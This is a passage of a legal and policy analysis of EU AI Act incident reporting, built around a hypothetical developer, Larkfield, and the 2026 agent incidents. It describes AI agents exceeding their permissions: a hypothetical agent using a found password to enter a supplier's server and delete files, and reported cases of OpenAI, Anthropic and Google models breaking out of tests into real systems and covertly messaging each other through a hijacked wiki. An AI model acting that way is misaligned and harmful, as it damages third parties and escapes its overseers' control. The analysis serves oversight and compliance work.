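If a thief copies Larkfield's weights but hasn't yet used them, the theft is probably not a serious incident under Article 3(49), because nobody has died and no infrastructure has failed. The Code doesn't clearly change this, because its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing reading. On a strict reading, the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the listed harms. The theft would then be a near miss, which the Code does not require a company to report separately.

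In its FAQ, the Commission reads the reporting duty more broadly, to include serious breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, because they may affect the provider's duties to mitigate systemic risk and keep the model secure. This makes sense as policy, since a thief can run a stolen model without its filters, and a report made after the first attack is too late to prevent it. But the reading is less convincing as an interpretation of the text, because Article 3(49) doesn't mention the duties to mitigate systemic risk or keep the model secure.

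The guidance isn't binding either, as Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). They doubt that the Act's definition covers the July break-in at Hugging Face. Herbosch considers the break-in reportable in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), but warns that future incidents may not be.

A signatory would struggle to defend not reporting a theft, because one of the Code's recitals calls for interpreting the chapter in line with the AI Office's guidance. A company like Meta, which hasn't signed, has a better argument for not reporting, though it might have to make it in court. Many breaches will be reportable anyway. If an intruder reaches personal data, the breach may infringe EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, and destroying a company's servers could be serious harm to property.

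The law also isn't entirely clear on how grave an incident must be to count as "serious," as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes in its coverage of an incident that OpenAI did not formally report. Article 3(49) sets no minimum cost or number of victims.

A company unsure whether to report an incident has good reason to do so, since the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, compares this with notifying data breaches under EU privacy law, which doesn't automatically lead to sanctions. It leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice.

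Incidents that happen before a model's release may also have to be reported. The European Commission's *Recital 115* covers serious incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use, so a company can't dismiss a break-in just because the model was still in testing.

### When the period starts, and what the company sends

The deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be weeks after the event. They are set in calendar days, so weekends count. If an incident falls into two categories, the company must meet the shorter deadline. The Code allows delays only in exceptional circumstances.

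The company must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. The Code doesn't specify when a suspicion becomes awareness. A cautious company would count the deadline from its first reasonable suspicion, because a later start would let it postpone reporting by investigating slowly.

The initial report must contain, to the best of the company's knowledge:

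- when the incident began and ended, at least approximately;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events that led to it;
- the model involved;
- a description of the available material on the model's involvement;
- what the company has done or intends to do;
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do.

The company can provide the root cause analysis later, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. It can also wait to report any pattern from its monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. If the company doesn't yet have some of the information, it records the gap in the report.

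Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an intermediate report at least every four weeks. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days of resolution. The company must keep the documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The template has no field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, though act legal would have expected one. Until the Commission adds it, a company can put the status and a case number in the title.

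A second template covers high-risk AI systems. The Commission released it in draft, with guidance, in September 2025, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025). The guidance covers the separate reporting duty in Article 73, not the one for general-purpose models. A developer that also sells high-risk systems may have to report under both duties, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* advises such companies to align the two processes where possible.

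Other jurisdictions have their own deadlines. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. Fischer and Presta list three American state laws adopted since then. California allows 15 days for critical safety incidents, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. These laws define incidents differently from the EU, so a company needs to check each incident against every law. It can still collect the facts once and work to the shortest deadline.

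### A breach at Larkfield

Larkfield launches its model on 1 June 2027. Three months later, an online shop asks Larkfield's coding agent to repair a failing stock import. The agent finds a password in an old file, uses it to log into the server of the shop's software supplier and deletes files it takes for duplicates. The supplier's service goes down for a day, and 300 other shops can't take orders.

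| Date in 2027 | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 2 September | The agent enters the server and deletes the files | Nobody at Larkfield notices |
| Friday 3 September | The supplier reports an intrusion from one of Larkfield's network addresses | The security engineer on call triages the alert and preserves the logs |
| Saturday 4 September | The logs show that the agent did it, and the five-day period begins | The Head of Product cuts the agent's access to outside servers |
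| Sunday 5 September | Larkfield classifies the event as a serious cybersecurity breach | The Vice President for the Framework decides, with legal advice from the compliance officer |
| Tuesday 7 September | The initial report goes to the AI Office, two days before the deadline | The compliance officer assembles it and the Vice President signs |
| Tuesday 5 October | The intermediate report is due, four weeks after the first | The Vice President's team adds what it has learned about the cause |
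| Wednesday 20 October | Larkfield resolves the incident | The Head of Product finishes the repairs and the Vice President finishes a new risk assessment |
| Friday 17 December | The final report goes out, because day 60 is a Sunday | The Vice President signs, after the Head of Internal Audit has checked the investigation |

The Code makes the executives who own the risk responsible for managing the response, but it doesn't specify who decides whether an event is reportable. Larkfield doesn't leave that decision to the Head of Product, who launched the agent and would have to explain the failure. The Vice President judges how severe the event is, and the compliance officer explains the legal categories. If they disagree, Larkfield reports the event. Both need deputies who can act on weekends, because the five-day deadline could pass while one of them is traveling.

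To find the root cause, Larkfield uses members of the Vice President's testing team and security engineers who didn't build the agent. They find that Larkfield's filter checked users' requests but not the commands the agent issued. The shop's request was harmless, so the filter let it through.

The intrusion ended on 2 September, but the Code treats an incident as resolved only when the company has adopted measures to rectify the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Larkfield therefore has to help the supplier recover its files and reassess the agent before it can treat the incident as resolved. Because companies make that judgement themselves, one that wanted to stop sending updates could declare an incident resolved after a quick patch, so the AI Office has reason to check what the new assessment covered.

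### What the incident changes in the documents

In its Model Report, Larkfield had justified the release partly by the filter's ability to stop cyberattacks. The breach undermines that justification, so Larkfield must repeat the full risk assessment and update the report without waiting for the six-monthly update on 1 December.

An urgent fix doesn't have to wait for this paperwork, because the incident, not a change to the model, triggered the update. Larkfield can cut the agent's access on the first Saturday and document the effect later.

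The breach also gives Larkfield reason to review its Framework early. In assessing the Framework's adequacy, Larkfield finds that all its cyber tests involved a malicious user, and none measured whether the agent exceeds its permissions while doing a legitimate task. In assessing adherence, it finds that the Framework requires a weekly review of agent logs, but the team skipped two reviews in August. Patching the filter alone would address neither problem. Larkfield needs a new test for the first and more staff time for the second.

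Competitors may also have to act, since an incident or near miss involving a "similar model" can undermine their Model Reports. But Larkfield reports to the authorities, and Commitment 9 doesn't require anyone to pass the report on to other developers. They may learn of the problem only if Larkfield makes it public or the AI Office warns them.

### Near misses

The Code defines a *near miss* as a case where a serious incident could have occurred but did not. The Code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss, but the company must take it into account when identifying risks. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss only months later, for example in an updated Model Report, or after a real incident.

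Near misses help a company estimate how often an incident will happen. Larkfield's investigators search the agent's logs and find 14 earlier occasions since June when it tried a password it had come across and failed to get in. Including the break-in, that makes 15 attempts in about three months, or 60 a year if use stays constant. With one success in 15, the best estimate is four break-ins a year, but it is uncertain because it rests on a single success. A 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.2% to 32%, or from one break-in in ten years to 19 a year. Larkfield knows fairly well how often the agent tries but has little idea how often it will succeed, so it makes sense to stop the attempts rather than rely on other companies' passwords to keep the agent out.

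The definition is very broad, because almost any dangerous request that a filter blocks "could have" led to harm. Larkfield needs a narrower rule for which events staff should examine. It might log every event in which only luck or a single remaining safeguard prevented serious harm. The 14 failed logins would qualify, but a malware request would not if the model refused it and the filter would also have caught it.

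### Collecting evidence before anything happens

Samwald and colleagues explain in a recital that companies need to start keeping records before an incident happens, because the relevant information is often dispersed and may have been lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of the incident. If Larkfield had deleted agent logs after 30 days, its investigators would have found no failed logins from June or July and would have concluded that the behaviour was new.

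The logs are useful only if they also show the conditions under which the model acted. For each session, Larkfield should record the model version, the system prompt, the available tools, the active safeguards and the commands the agent issued. Otherwise, engineers may test a newer version of the model and be unable to reproduce the failure.

Keeping all agent logs would also be risky because they contain customers' code and personal data. Larkfield could delete most full transcripts after a short period, keep limited technical data for longer and automatically preserve any session that someone reports or a monitor flags.

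Some incidents won't appear in logs, so the Code also requires signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. To make reporting easier, they must tell users, companies that build on the model and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the company or the authorities. The suggested methods include anonymous channels and incident forms.

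The supplier in the example was not a Larkfield customer, so the form has to be open to anyone. Its messages should go to someone who will read them even on a Friday evening, not to a general support inbox. Larkfield should also write into its contracts that companies building on its model will notify it quickly and preserve their own logs, because they may hold the only record of the requests their software sent to the model. If anyone can download a model, its developer may have no usage logs and depends almost entirely on reports from outside.

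Companies that build on a model have some leverage if its provider ignores them, because Article 89(2) of the Act lets them complain to the European Commission that the provider has infringed its duties. The Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* lists the reporting of serious incidents among the possible grounds.

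## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about reporting?

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic used or broke into other organisations' computer systems. The duty to report serious incidents already applied, but the Commission could not yet enforce the rules because its powers began on 2 August.

| Case | When it happened | When it became public | What the AI Office received |
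|---|---|---|---|
| German-language wiki (OpenAI) | About two months in spring | Early September | A report, on most accounts, but the Commission won't disclose its date |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | 11 September | No formal report by 18 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Early July | 21 July | Notice before publication, and a report |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 30 July | Notice before publication |

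### The four cases

OpenAI's agents took over a dormant wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, leaving roughly 18,000 posts, about 300 a day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm. Outside researchers discovered the takeover. OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks when the company confirmed it on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the models acted in ways their developer didn't intend.

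The sources disagree on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. The Next Web, citing Reuters, writes that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when it arrived. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the case. Euractiv relied on its earlier coverage of a Commission warning that incident reports are not a "tick-box" exercise. Regnier used the same expression when he confirmed the filing, so both accounts probably come from the same remarks. The Next Web's account seems more likely to be right because it names an official who confirmed a specific document. But without the date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed when its leadership learned of the wiki or only after the researchers had found it.

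RubyGems is an online registry from which programmers download software. On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May, in part by trying to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest of the researchers' account. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal report.

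The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, was the most serious of OpenAI's cases. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models spent about four days inside the platform's systems, according to the TechTimes article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* (2026). The models also reached a customer's computing account at a second company, Modal Labs. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. It called the incident unprecedented, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

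Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records. It reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations and found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. In the worst case, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 outside computers, and the model used a security company's credentials to gain further access. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

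The 15-day limit in Article 73, which TechTimes compares with these dates, applies to high-risk AI systems. If the intrusions counted as serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code, Anthropic had five days from learning of them to submit its first report. It evidently knew about them by 27 July, so the report would have been due by 1 August at the latest.

### When the AI Office learned about Hugging Face

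Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that he cited this in urging the AI Office to be more active. Bastians and Herbosch, by contrast, write that OpenAI disclosed the events to both the AI Office and the public.

A Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission "bilaterally" before their incidents became public, according to Reuters (Foo, 2026). If so, the AI Office knew about the Hugging Face incident before 21 July, contrary to what Benifei said. He and his colleagues may well not have known, since incident reports go to the AI Office and not to Parliament.

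The official didn't say how far ahead OpenAI gave notice or whether the notice was a formal incident report. OpenAI did file one for the Hugging Face incident, as Euractiv and Fischer and Presta both report, but it may have done so after the blog post. For Anthropic, the official confirmed only that the company had informed the Commission and would send more information.

Benifei's underlying worry still applies after the correction. The AI Office knew about the break-in early because OpenAI chose to report it, and the office had no means of detecting it independently.

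### Who decided what was serious

Under the Code, the companies themselves made the first judgement about whether an incident was serious. OpenAI reached different conclusions in cases that outsiders might have grouped together. Euractiv infers from OpenAI's record that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly, but this inference is weaker if OpenAI did report the wiki incident, which did little damage. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI reports incidents when it accepts the account of what happened. It admitted the misalignment on the wiki, but it disputes the researchers' account of the RubyGems incident.

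The evidence does not show that the Act required OpenAI to file the missing RubyGems report, although *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes it as required. OpenAI says nothing harmful happened, while the researchers say agents tried to exploit a flaw. A failed attempt is a near miss, which needs no separate report. OpenAI would have had to report only if the agents had succeeded or done some other serious damage.

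The wiki is harder to classify. Agents exchanged hundreds of unplanned messages a day on a stranger's website, which is fairly direct evidence of loss of control, one of the Code's four listed risks. But the reporting categories all describe harm, so unintended behaviour without a concrete consequence has no obvious reporting deadline, as The Next Web points out. US state laws have much the same gap. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition of a critical safety incident in California's law, or the nearly identical definitions in New York and Illinois.

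A company's label for an event can also affect which staff examine it. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). A miscommunication with an outside testing firm had left the test machines connected to the internet. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth case, and in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The engineers who maintain the test machines would normally handle an operational failure, and they would fix the connection. Only the finding of misalignment gives the staff responsible for systemic risk a reason to re-examine the model.

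### How the warnings travelled

Outsiders noticed the wiki and RubyGems cases before OpenAI publicly disclosed either. Anthropic's intrusions went unnoticed for up to three months, until news from a competitor prompted the company to look. Only six of 141,006 runs were bad, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one. Anthropic found the six because it had kept the records and searched all of them.

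Anthropic could react to the Hugging Face case only because OpenAI had made it public. If OpenAI had filed just a confidential report, which nobody has to pass on to competitors, Anthropic's April intrusion might have gone undiscovered. This is a good argument for publishing at least a short notice of such incidents, even when the full report has to stay confidential.

In other cases the company knew about the incident but took a month or more to disclose it. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test by an outside lab, and did so when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. According to Fischer and Presta, who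 describe both delays, OpenAI apologised to Australia and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

The Code's initial report is meant to let companies tell a government about an incident before they know what happened, since they can leave gaps in it and fill them later. Companies understandably want to finish investigating first, and an investigator can always find more evidence to check. The person who investigates therefore shouldn't be the one who decides when to report.

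### Would a written procedure have changed the outcome?

When these events occurred, signatories were already required to have a process for tracking and reporting serious incidents. In the Hugging Face case, some process at OpenAI evidently worked, since the Commission heard about the incident before the public did. The incident was also easy to recognise, and OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet, because the victim was a well-known company that could investigate the break-in and publish its own findings.

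A better reporting procedure would probably have helped most with the wiki incident. Leadership knew about it for weeks, but the information went no further. A rule that named someone to decide whether to report, and set a fixed deadline, would have required a decision. It would have helped less with the RubyGems incident. If OpenAI didn't notice in May what its agents were doing, it had nothing to escalate, and by September it disputed the facts. No reporting rule would have prevented the intrusions. That would have taken better isolation of the tests and live monitoring.

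For a company like Larkfield, these cases suggest a trigger based on what the agent did, since the harm is often unclear at first. Its rule might require an engineer who sees an agent contact a system outside its permitted environment to tell the Vice President for the Framework within 24 hours, whether or not any damage is visible. The Vice President would then have two days to decide whether to report, and would write down the reasons for not reporting. Someone also has to inform the owner of the affected system, because a report to the AI Office doesn't do that. Anthropic did this within four days of starting its search.

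Under this rule, Larkfield would have escalated the wiki after the first post that anyone noticed. The rule would also produce many false alarms, for instance whenever an agent follows a link it was supposed to ignore. These seem bearable as long as the rule only starts a short internal review. A record of decisions not to report would let the audit department or the AI Office see later how narrowly the company reads the law.

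On 16 September, OpenAI announced a new internal framework meant to speed up its reporting of misalignment, and disclosed further cases. Given the wiki, whether the framework covers events that cause no damage matters more than how fast the reporting is.

### Does the Act reach a model that is still in testing?

Several lawyers doubt that the companies had a legal duty to report the incidents. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models before they reach the market. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but that it's unclear how the exemption applies when a supposedly contained test affects real systems. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, has called on the Commission to explain its interpretation as soon as possible.

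The exclusion for real-world testing doesn't help the Commission much. Article 3 of the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. A developer that meant to keep its agent in a simulation wasn't running such a trial.

#### The case against

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him at length. He says that lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and that it is a stretch to claim a company has put an agent into service when the agent got out by itself. The Act's wording supports him on the last point, because it defines "putting into service" as supplying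 a system for first use, for its intended purpose.

The definitions of a provider and a general-purpose model, also in Article 3, support the same conclusion, because they depend on placing a model on the market and exclude models used only for research before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, so using its powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". He compares the problem with EU product liability law, under which a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. He asks whether that argument should be enough when an AI agent escapes, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it.

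#### The Commission's case

The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply throughout a model's lifecycle, from the start of its large pre-training run until the model is retired. The Code uses similar language, and its signatories have agreed to manage risk during development.

Parts of the Act support this reading. A developer must notify the Commission when it learns that a model will cross the compute threshold, often before training begins, so the law has some effect before release. Recital 115 also mentions serious incidents caused by a model's development. But a recital can only help interpret the articles, and the Code, which exists to explain the Act, can't extend it.

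The lifecycle language answers only part of the question. It makes sense to treat the tests that preceded a model's sale as part of its life, but if the company never sells the model, there may be no provider in the legal sense, and then it doesn't matter when the lifecycle began. A company also may not know on the day of an incident whether it will sell the model, since the incident might lead it to cancel the release.

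A Commission official took a narrower position, telling Euronews anonymously, "We won't enforce in the testing phase". The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

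This policy is sensible because it avoids policing every experiment in California, but it is harder to find in the text of the Act. The Act mentions impact on the EU market in its definition of systemic risk, which describes the dangers a company must manage, not the models to which the law applies. The official's position is also hard to reconcile with the lifecycle statement. If the duties apply from pre-training onwards, a dangerous test can breach them even if nothing escapes, and the Commission would be choosing not to act. For now, the Commission is asking questions on this broader basis. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its requests for information cover whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

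#### Why the next case may differ

Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The facts of the case make this distinction plausible, because whether an incident is reportable depends a good deal on which models took part. MLex describes the models as unreleased. TechTimes lists GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model, and The Next Web reports OpenAI's statement that an internal research model was mainly responsible.

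If Sol was on the EU market when it took part in the break-in, OpenAI had duties under Article 55 as its provider, and it would be odd if those duties lapsed whenever OpenAI's staff ran the model in a test. On that basis, OpenAI had to report the break-in if the harm was serious enough. If the research model had acted alone, the same break-in might have fallen under the exemption, even though the victims would have suffered the same harm and the research model was the more capable of the two.

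Fischer and Presta doubt that even the Hugging Face break-in did enough harm to meet the Act's definition, so a future case may fail on both grounds. Benifei believes the Commission already has the legal powers it needs, but the last power he listed for Soares was to restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market".

### If the strongest models stay inside the company

The dispute may soon matter beyond tests. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements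 could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

Anthropic's point is consistent with the year's incidents, since an unreleased model was mainly responsible for OpenAI's worst one. Yet deciding not to release a model could remove much of the EU's oversight of it. The Model Report is due when a model reaches the market, so a model that is never released would not need one. Whether the company would have to report a break-in by that model depends on the unresolved argument about the exemption.

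The Commission's guidance covers some internal use, such as processes essential to a product or service provided to others. It probably doesn't cover a model that only checks mathematical proofs for a company's researchers. It might well cover a model that writes the training data and much of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe, but the company could argue that it would have built the chatbot anyway, only more slowly. Nobody has tested either argument in court.

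Larkfield could settle the matter for itself by stating in its Framework that its incident rules apply from the first day of training, whether or not it intends to sell the model. The AI Office could then check Larkfield's conduct against that promise. The company's lawyers may advise against this, because the promise would create evidence of a breach in cases where the law might not have required anything.

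## What does the AI Office ask developers, and what can it do with the answers?

Most supervision starts with a technical compliance dialogue, in which the AI Office informally examines how a provider assesses and reduces systemic risk, and clarifies what it expects. The European Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and planned to continue or even intensify them after its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can use its formal powers when a dialogue isn't enough.

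Dialogue with a developer gets the AI Office only the information and access that the company agrees to give. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its new model Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, to about 40 large technology companies. The Commission asked for information about the risks and held a first meeting with the company, according to The Star's *EU in talks with Anthropic over risks of AI model Mythos* (2026). IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the next month, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a model with similar skills, while Anthropic remained under pressure to do the same. In late July, the AI Office and its outside evaluators were still struggling to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

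By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The new powers may have helped ENISA get access, but Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos before those powers took effect.

### From questions to a recall

Four articles of the AI Act contain the formal powers.

| Article | What the Commission can do |
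|---|---|
| 91 | Demand the documentation required by Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance |
| 92 | Test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand the access they need |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

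The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" before it uses any of the first three powers, but it doesn't have to. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that if a provider offers commitments during this dialogue that would address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

#### Testing the model

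The Commission can evaluate a model when a provider's answers don't settle whether it complies, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, its access can include the weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also set a deadline and a minimum speed. Speed matters because a test that needs 10,000 attempts would take 200 days if the provider allowed only 50 a day.

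The Commission may also require a provider to switch off logs of what the evaluators do, as far as this is needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise a company could learn the test questions and train its next model on them. But after the break-ins of 2026, an obvious concern is that if an agent escaped during a hacking test with the logs off, the company would have no record of where it went. Evaluators would therefore be wise to keep full logs of their own.

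#### Orders and interim measures

The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, so a worrying answer alone isn't enough. Evaluations take time, but in urgent cases the implementing regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market. These require only a prima facie finding of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

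A company subject to such a measure might challenge its legal basis. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for fining proceedings. A temporary ban on a model seems to go beyond procedural detail, and a court would have to decide whether those provisions allow it.

Recalls have practical limits too. The Commission can have a hosted model switched off for European users, but it can't retrieve copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab told Soares that a provider could also say it has shut down the model and now uses a different one. He wants regulators to clarify which measures could prevent the next incident, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer fixes the problem.

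#### Fines, including for bad answers

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringes the Act's rules;
- fails to comply with a request for information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- ignores a measure requested under Article 93;
- refuses access to a model for an evaluation.

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, since 3% of that is €15 million. If Larkfield has a turnover of €200 million, its maximum fine is €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion.

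Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all four cases, so Christoph is also wrong to give a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for failed information requests and refused access. If misleading answers carried a third of the penalty, a company might find it cheaper to mislead the Commission than to admit an infringement. As the law stands, a misleading answer adds a second ground for a fine, with the same maximum as the first. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

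Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can then see the documents behind the findings, though only its outside lawyers and experts get the fullest version. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. On 26 August, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them. The Commission publicly confirmed that number on 1 September, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026). Published accounts date the first requests anywhere from 24 August to 1 September because they describe these different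 events.

Mätzler's account of the requests is first-hand, because his firm, Prighter, is a paid representative for providers of general-purpose models. He is therefore a good source for the date and wording of the requests, but he also has a commercial interest in persuading developers that they need a representative and that the requests are demanding.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can leave a "simple request" unanswered without risking a fine. The AI Act contains no such exception, so a developer that relied on the title and didn't answer could be fined.

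Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier described two strands of questions, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. In the safety strand, the AI Office asked how providers protect their models against security threats, monitor them after release and let outsiders test them. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Commission also pressed providers that had published no summary of their training content.

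#### Did OpenAI and Anthropic receive one?

The Commission has never named the recipients. In mid-September, Cornelißen reported that the requests had gone mainly to companies that weren't yet in informal contact with the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic were already in contact, which suggested that they might not have received requests in the August round.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge, described the recipients differently, telling the AI Office's scientific advisers on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, as Constantin recounts. In Dublin on 14 October, she confirmed that the AI Office had asked about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", again without naming any recipients. The same day, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests because the AI Office found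 the documents they had volunteered after the summer's incidents insufficient. Bot Mutiny's summary of that report says Virkkunen disclosed that the two companies had received requests, but she named neither in these statements.

The Commission has confirmed the requests and their subjects, but the claim that both companies had received one by mid-October comes from Euronews. It is very probably true, since Virkkunen's description of the recipients fits them. No public statement establishes whether their letters were part of the August round or came later.

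Euronews also wrote that the EU "is investigating" the two companies, which is true in the ordinary sense of the word. But a request for information is a preliminary step, and the Commission has to open proceedings separately before it can impose a fine.

### Answering a request at Larkfield

Wilson Sonsini advises providers to set up a procedure for such requests in advance, with a clear owner, an escalation path, legal review and accuracy checks. It also recommends keeping the company's documents consistent with one another. The AI Office already holds a signatory's Framework, Model Reports and incident reports, and can compare a new answer with them.

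Suppose the AI Office sends Larkfield a request in January 2028 covering the subjects of the first round. The letter may reach Larkfield's representative in the EU first, so the mandate should require the representative to forward it the same day. The compliance officer is the single point of contact, because departments that wrote to the AI Office separately could easily give different figures for the same test. She splits the letter into questions, gives each one an owner and asks the AI Office at once about anything unclear.

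| Subject | Evidence to have ready | Who checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against theft | The Security Goal, access lists and results of simulated attacks | A security engineer who didn't write it |
| External evaluators | Contracts, dates of access, versions supplied and requests refused | The head of the testing team |
| Monitoring of use | Monitoring rules, samples of flagged sessions and records of skipped reviews | An engineer who works with the logs |
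| Training content and copyright | The published summary, the list of data sources and crawler settings | The manager for training data |

Larkfield should assemble most of this file at launch, because the deadline for answering the letter leaves little time to reconstruct what happened eight months earlier. Assembling it early can also reveal missing records, such as the dates on which evaluators had access, even if nobody ever asks for them.

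Legal review is the stage at which a good answer can lose its content. Imagine that the head of testing drafts this reply about the evaluators:

> They worked for 20 business days. They did not receive the version with the fewest safeguards until day 12 because our security team had not approved the transfer.

A lawyer who worries about the second sentence might change the reply to:

> They had 20 business days and access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

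The new answer is accurate, but a reader would assume that the evaluators had that version of the model for all 20 days, when they had it for nine. The evaluators and Larkfield's security team know what happened, and the Commission could treat the answer as incomplete or misleading.

The lawyer can still check that the reply answers the question, mark trade secrets and compare the figures with those in the Model Report. She can also add context, for example that the evaluators agreed nine days were enough, if they did. A sensible rule lets lawyers add or clarify facts, but not remove one unless the technical checker agrees that the answer remains accurate and complete without it. The Vice President for the Framework then approves the safety answers, and the compliance officer keeps a copy with the evidence for each statement. If a mistake turns up later, that record would help Larkfield argue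 that it wasn't negligent.

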